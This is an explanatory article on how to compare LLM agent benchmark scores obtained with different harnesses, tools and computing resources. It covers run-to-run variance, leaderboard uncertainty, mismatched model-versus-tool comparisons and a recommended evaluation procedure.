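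The researchers then repeated one set-up, Sonnet with the tool-calling harness, without changing anything. The score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because Sonnet completed two tasks it had failed the first time. That change is twice as large as the leads that determined how Haiku and GPT-4o ranked against each other.

Even the swing of 0.267 could be due to chance. GPT-4o did better under the tool-calling harness on six tasks and better under ReAct on two. If the harness made no difference, each of these eight tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. ReAct was the worst harness for all three models, though, which is some evidence that the harness affects scores, but not that it changes the ranking.

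The repeated run also gives a rough idea of how often models would appear to swap places with no change at all. If a fraction f of results flips between identical runs with n tasks, and flips are equally likely in both directions, the measured gap between two models varies by about

σ = √(f / n)

With f = 2/15, σ is 9.4 percentage points for 15 tasks and 2.8 points for 165. If one model is truly 5 points better, a single run on 15 tasks would rank the two models in the wrong order about 30% of the time, and two runs would produce different winners about 42% of the time. On 165 tasks, two runs would produce different winners only about 8% of the time. These figures are based on one repeated run and assume normally distributed scores, so they show only the scale of the problem.

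By this estimate, the 14.5-point leads that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 each held on GAIA are too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but many other swaps in that table involve smaller gaps. The estimate also doesn't cover faults that affect a whole run, such as the one that may have lowered Opus 4's score. Kapoor and colleagues could have found such faults by repeating runs, but they ran most of the leaderboard only once because of the cost.

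### Large swings on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The benchmark is large enough that variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences of this size.

We can't tell from these ranges whether the models would swap places. If both figures are percentage points and come from the same change of harness, the gap between the models would change by 4 points when both scores move in the same direction and by 26 when they move in opposite directions. Epoch AI finds that the harness matters most for weaker models. If so, a better harness would usually narrow the gap between a strong model and a weak one, and it would reverse their order only if the strong model gained much less than the weak one or its score fell.

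Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the vendors' own products to measure the best performance available. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks complete agent systems and reports their quality and cost, which is more useful to a buyer choosing a system.

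## How to compare results obtained with different tools

A company choosing between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may find one published score for each, obtained with different tools. Whether those scores help depends on what the company is deciding. To choose a model for the tools it already has, it needs scores for both models with those tools. If it is deciding whether to give its current agent a shell, it needs scores for the same model with and without one.

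### Stating the question first

Statisticians call the quantity that a study is meant to estimate its estimand. Guidance for clinical trials requires researchers to define it, because "does the drug work?" can mean several things when some patients stop taking the drug. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies the same idea to evaluations of agents' tools. The main parts of the definition are what changes (the treatment), which tasks count (the population), the outcome, the budget, and how the results are combined (the summary). Here is how the company might fill them in:

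| Part | Choosing a model | Deciding whether to add a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5, both with the company's typed tools | A shell added to the typed tools, with the same model |
| Population | Last month's customer requests | Last month's customer requests |
| Outcome | Whether the agent fully resolves the request | Whether the agent fully resolves the request, and the cost |
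| Budget | At most $1 per request | No limit |
| Summary | Difference in average success | Differences in average success and average cost |

The number of steps an agent is allowed can affect which method does better. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues of web agents that learn reusable routines as they work. The researchers compared three such methods with a plain agent that had 15 steps instead of the usual 10 and read a trimmed version of each page. Overall, the plain agent did as well or better, often with fewer tokens. The routines may still help an agent limited to 10 steps, so a company that can't raise the limit might want them. A company that pays by the token might prefer the plain agent.

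### Comparing runs that used a tool with runs that didn't

Comparing the success rates of logged runs that did and didn't call a tool is not a reliable way to measure the tool's effect, because the agent decides when to call it. If the agent searches the web mostly for hard questions, search will look harmful even if it helps every time.

Running each task again without the tool controls for differences in difficulty, but not for differences between runs of the same task. Zhang shows this with a coin-flip example. Suppose a tool is useless and every run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent calls the tool only in the runs that are going to succeed. All the runs with a call then succeed, while separate runs of the same tasks without the tool succeed half the time, so the tool appears to add 50 percentage points. Conversely, an agent that calls a tool only after making a mistake will make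 the tool look worse than it is.

The choice of comparison can change whether a tool appears to help. Cho and Park tested 17 models that could look up stored instructions for coding and mathematics tasks. According to Zhang, models could do better in runs where they looked something up than in runs where they didn't, yet worse than they did on the same tasks with the lookup switched off.

A sound comparison includes every run, whether or not the agent called the tool. It measures the effect of making the tool available, which can differ from the effect of calling it. For example, a tool's description might change how the model approaches a task even if the model never calls the tool.

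To measure the effect of a single call, an evaluator can save a run just before the call, then continue it several times with the call and several times without it. Inserting a new result into an old log is less reliable, because the agent might have acted differently after seeing that result. In one study that Zhang reviews, switching to a different model partway through a run changed 61% to 94% of the later actions. The study didn't test changes of tools, but a different tool result could have a similar effect.

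### What a place on a leaderboard compares

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) treats each leaderboard entry as a complete configuration, including the model, harness, tools, instructions, stopping rule, grader and budget. A claim about the model alone requires testing several models, each in several harnesses.

Even comparisons between complete configurations are often uncertain. Huang analysed the public results for SWE-bench Verified, where 134 submissions attempted the same 500 issues from 12 software projects. Some projects supply many more issues than others, so Huang gave each project equal weight. Huang counted a lead only if it was at least 2 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

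The top ten submissions form 45 pairs. Only five pairs had a clear winner regardless of the weighting, 39 were too close or too uncertain to call, and one had a result that depended on the weighting. With a stricter interval that accounts for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

For example, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% of the issues, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%, a difference of two issues. When each project was weighted equally, TRAE led 78.0% to 76.8%. Both intervals run from about 69% to more than 83%, so neither ranking is well supported.

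The formula used earlier for repeated runs, √(f / n), also shows why so many pairs of systems remain unresolved. If two systems with similar scores get different results on 20% of the 500 issues, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,900 issues.

### A mismatched comparison

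The experiment by Mak and colleagues, which gave two models either a shell or typed tools, shows how misleading a mismatched comparison can be. On The Agent Company, Opus 4.8 with a shell scored 69.4% and GPT-5.5 with typed tools scored 45.3%. Anyone who saw only these two scores might conclude that Opus 4.8 is far better at office work. The other two scores show otherwise:

| | Shell (95% interval) | Typed tools (95% interval) | Gain from the shell |
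|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 24.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 21.8 points |
| Opus 4.8's lead | 2.3 points | −0.4 points | |

The 24.1-point gap can be split into a model part and a tool part in two ways. One compares the models with the shell and then changes GPT-5.5's tools:

69.4 − 45.3 = (69.4 − 67.1) + (67.1 − 45.3) = 2.3 + 21.8

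The other changes Opus 4.8's tools and then compares the models with typed tools:

69.4 − 45.3 = (69.4 − 44.9) + (44.9 − 45.3) = 24.5 − 0.4

Both are correct. They differ by 2.7 points because Opus 4.8 gained that much more from the shell than GPT-5.5 did. Either way, almost all of the gap comes from the tools.

When both models use the same tools, their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, though this doesn't prove that the models are equally good. If the scores were independent, the interval for Opus 4.8's 2.3-point lead with the shell would run from about −6 to 10 points. The actual interval is probably narrower because both models attempted the same tasks, but we can't tell from these scores which model is better. The effect of the tools is much clearer, since both shell intervals lie entirely above both typed-tool intervals.

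The opposite mismatch would have led to the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.5 with a shell scored 22.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 with typed tools.

On APEX-Agents, with the same kind of mismatch, Opus 4.8 scores 48.5% and GPT-5.5 scores 39.8%, a gap of 8.7 points. When both models use the same tools, Opus 4.8 leads by 3.9 points with the shell and 1.3 points with typed tools. The difference between the models therefore accounts for between 15% and 45% of the gap, depending on which tools are used to measure it. On The Agent Company it accounts for at most 10%, so a correction worked out on one benchmark can't simply be applied to another.

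### One common list for every model

The simplest policy is to give every model the same tools. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 models in a single harness, with no instructions or retry rules written for particular models. It avoided commercial harnesses because a score obtained in one partly reflects the company's engineering, and nobody can reproduce the score once the company updates its product. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) switched off the built-in tools of an existing harness for its benchmark, TAE-Bench, and gave 27 models the same 27 tools for working with documents, images, audio and code.

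One objection to this policy is that a shared list may suit some models better than others. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness and compared the new scores with the originally reported ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, largely because the original harness had often failed to read its commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points on three sets of customer-service tasks.

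Some rankings changed too. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o had scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the shared harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is older and generally weaker, so it is unlikely to be better at this work. Based on the logs, the researchers suspect that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. A shared harness can therefore distort results too.

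Ye and colleagues looked for signs that their harness favoured Claude and found none. The harness rejected 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls as badly formed, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.3% across all models. This is good evidence that the models could use the call format, but a model can make valid calls and still perform worse than it would with the tools it was trained on.

Models also keep some of their own patterns of tool use when they share the same tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues compared how pairs of models divided their tool calls on tasks that both had solved. The average distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical, was 0.379 for models from the same company and 0.446 for models from different companies. The difference is modest, and shared connection software may explain part of it, but it is consistent with training shaping tool preferences.

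A common tool list is useful even if it isn't neutral, because it shows how the models compare with those tools and other researchers can check the result. To find out how much the ranking depends on the list, an evaluator can repeat the test with a second common list of a different design, such as typed tools instead of a shell.

### Each model's own or best tools

An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do has good reason to use the tools that suit it best. In a safety test, for example, a poorly matched harness could hide a dangerous ability. For the same reason, Epoch AI advises using vendors' own products when measuring the best available performance.

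A model's score can differ greatly between harnesses. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. A company's own product isn't necessarily the best choice for its model, though. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in several harnesses and found no harness that was best for all ten. The share of general tasks on which GLM-5.3 earned full credit varied by 13.5 points across harnesses.

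The weakness of this policy is that scores also reflect how much effort went into each harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that companies' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are 2% to 4% above the best open-source results. It attributes the difference to choices such as better instructions, more computation, and selecting among several candidate answers. A company with a large engineering team could gain a few points this way without improving its model.

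Choosing the best of several harnesses also inflates the result. Suppose four harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2 points above the true value. A company that tries four harnesses and reports the best score therefore gets an advantage from luck alone over a company that tries one.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving every model the same budget for trying out harnesses. They should choose the harness on practice tasks, then report its version and the score on new tasks. The score still describes the model and harness together, which is what a buyer of the whole product gets.

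### The tools used in deployment

A company that knows how it will use an agent can test the models with the tools it will provide. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell if the company can isolate the code the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling if security rules limit the agent to approved functions.

A company in the second situation would learn little from the shell scores. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 7.8 points on The Agent Company with programmatic tool calling. That lead was larger than with either the shell or ordinary typed tools, although the intervals overlap.

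Such results can be hard to apply elsewhere. Another company may have a different customer database or stricter permissions, and few companies can publish their internal tasks. But a company choosing its own agent doesn't need a universal ranking. Mak and colleagues suggest that it compare models and interfaces on its own work while keeping permissions and human review the same. Besides cost and failures, they suggest measuring how often the output meets users' needs and how much manual correction it requires.

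### Computing resources and other conditions

Two evaluations can use the same tools and still give agents different chances of success if their computing resources differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings that differed only in computing resources, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

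Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any container that exceeded its allowance, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. That share fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

Most of that gain came above three times the recommended amount. Below that level, success changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above it, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were preventing crashes and also helping the agent solve more tasks.

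One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing several large Python libraries and, under a strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The memory limit can therefore determine which AI models pass, even though all of them have "Python" on their list of tools.

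The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. The two should be close enough that scores do not clearly differ between them. Until evaluators document and match these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points.

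Other settings can have larger effects:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | A higher reasoning budget raised the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three runs by 23.6 points, but raised GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7 (Ye and colleagues) |
| Mode of the test | o4-mini's success on telephone-company tasks ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four modes (Huang) |
| Live or saved pages | GPT-4o mini scored 30.6% on a research benchmark with the live web and 68.3% with saved pages (Zhu, Li and colleagues) |
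| Grader | Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among four web agents, while an automatic grader ranked GPT-4o first (Huang) |

The saved pages came from the benchmark's official sources, so they probably made the task easier as well as more stable. Saved pages are still useful for comparing models, as long as every model gets the same ones.

### A procedure for comparing models and tools

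The evaluator should first record everything that determines what the agent can do. For each tool, this includes its version, what it can reach, and any service behind it, such as a search engine. The record should also cover the instructions, reasoning setting, time and token limits, and computing resources. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that online services are available and stopping the evaluation if one fails. Otherwise an outage could look like a failure by the model.

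Every configuration should attempt the same tasks. If one tool set lacks something a task requires, such as access to an account, the evaluator should report that task separately rather than drop it without saying so. Such tasks may account for much of the difference between the tool sets.

The tasks also have to measure the intended ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some requests were impossible and the grader accepted an empty response. The do-nothing agent did better than one based on GPT-4o. Running such an agent is an easy way to catch this kind of error.

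The central step is to run every model with every tool set. The evaluator can then measure how much one model's lead over another changes with the tools, which is the interaction described in the previous section. If the change is close to zero and its confidence interval is narrow, a single statement about the models' relative performance covers both tool sets. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the lead for each tool set separately. In the example from Mak and colleagues, the lead changes by 2.7 points, but the uncertainty is too large to say whether the tools affect it.

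Several recent studies use this kind of design. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) matched permissions and budgets but kept each harness's own instructions and way of presenting tools. Its main comparison covers three models, four harnesses and six benchmarks, with four runs of each task, or 35,472 planned attempts in total.

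A smaller comparison is much cheaper. Testing two models with two tool sets on the 174 tasks from The Agent Company, with three runs per task for each combination, would take 2,088 runs. This would cost about $1,500 in model fees at the average costs Mak and colleagues report for the shell and typed tools.

Repeated runs make the average score more precise, but a few runs can't reliably show which individual tasks a tool set makes harder. In Zhang's example, an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task with either tool set. After three runs per task with each tool set, about 34% of tasks will appear harder with the new tools, although none is. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this error. To show that a tool set makes particular tasks harder, the evaluator needs enough runs of each task to calculate an interval for it.

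A comparison should report costs next to scores, because two harnesses with nearly equal scores could have very different costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The same model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was statistically clear.

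Finally, the evaluator should report scores by the abilities that the tasks require, such as finding a source, calculating, or changing a record. Results on TAE-Bench show how much a single total can hide:

| Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work (148 tasks) | 77.7% | 66.9% |
| Strategic reasoning (43 tasks) | 25.6% | 41.9% |
| All 191 tasks | 66.0% | 61.3% |
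| Equal weight for the two groups | 51.6% | 54.4% |

Haiku 5.5 leads overall because most of the tasks are routine, but Sonnet 5.5 leads if both groups of tasks count equally. A company that mainly needs strategic reasoning would choose differently from one that mainly processes forms.

The evaluator should assign tasks to groups before running the agents. Grouping them later by which tools the agent called would repeat the problem in Zhang's coin-flip example, because the calls depend partly on how the run went. The group labels should also describe what a task requires instead of naming a tool, since an agent might read the same spreadsheet with a typed tool or with Python.

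### When only published scores exist

Most readers can't rerun the models, so they have to rely on the scores that laboratories and leaderboards publish. A buyer choosing between two complete products can compare their scores directly, even if they were obtained with different tools, provided that the buyer will use the chosen product as sold and that the tasks, grading and budgets match.

One more score can be enough to compare the models. If someone has tested GPT-5.5 with a shell in the same way as Opus 4.8, the reader can ignore the typed-tool score and compare the two shell scores. But two scores aren't necessarily comparable just because the benchmark and tools have the same names. Mak and colleagues warn against comparing their APEX-Agents scores with the public leaderboard, which uses the highest reasoning setting and a later version of the benchmark's software.

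If no matching score exists, a third model tested with both tool sets gives a rough estimate of the tools' effect. Suppose that model gained 20 points from the shell. Subtracting this from the 24.1-point gap leaves an estimated lead of about 4 points for Opus 4.8. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.5 would gain as much as the third model. This assumption can be badly wrong, as the uneven effects of changing the harness on GAIA showed.

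Results for individual tasks let a reader limit the comparison to tasks that both systems attempted, change the weights of different kinds of task, and calculate an interval for the gap, as Huang did for SWE-bench Verified. These adjustments can correct for differences in the tasks, but they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the model if each system was tested in only one configuration.

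If a model with fewer tools scores higher than a model with more, that is some evidence that it would also lead if both had the same tools, because extra tools usually help or make little difference. The evidence is weaker when the lead is small or when the longer tool list might have confused the other model.

A single published score can also serve as a lower bound. If the grading is sound and the agent didn't find leaked answers, a model that scores 45% with typed tools can do at least about that well on those tasks. It might solve some of the remaining 55% with other tools, just as GPT-5.5 scored higher with the shell.
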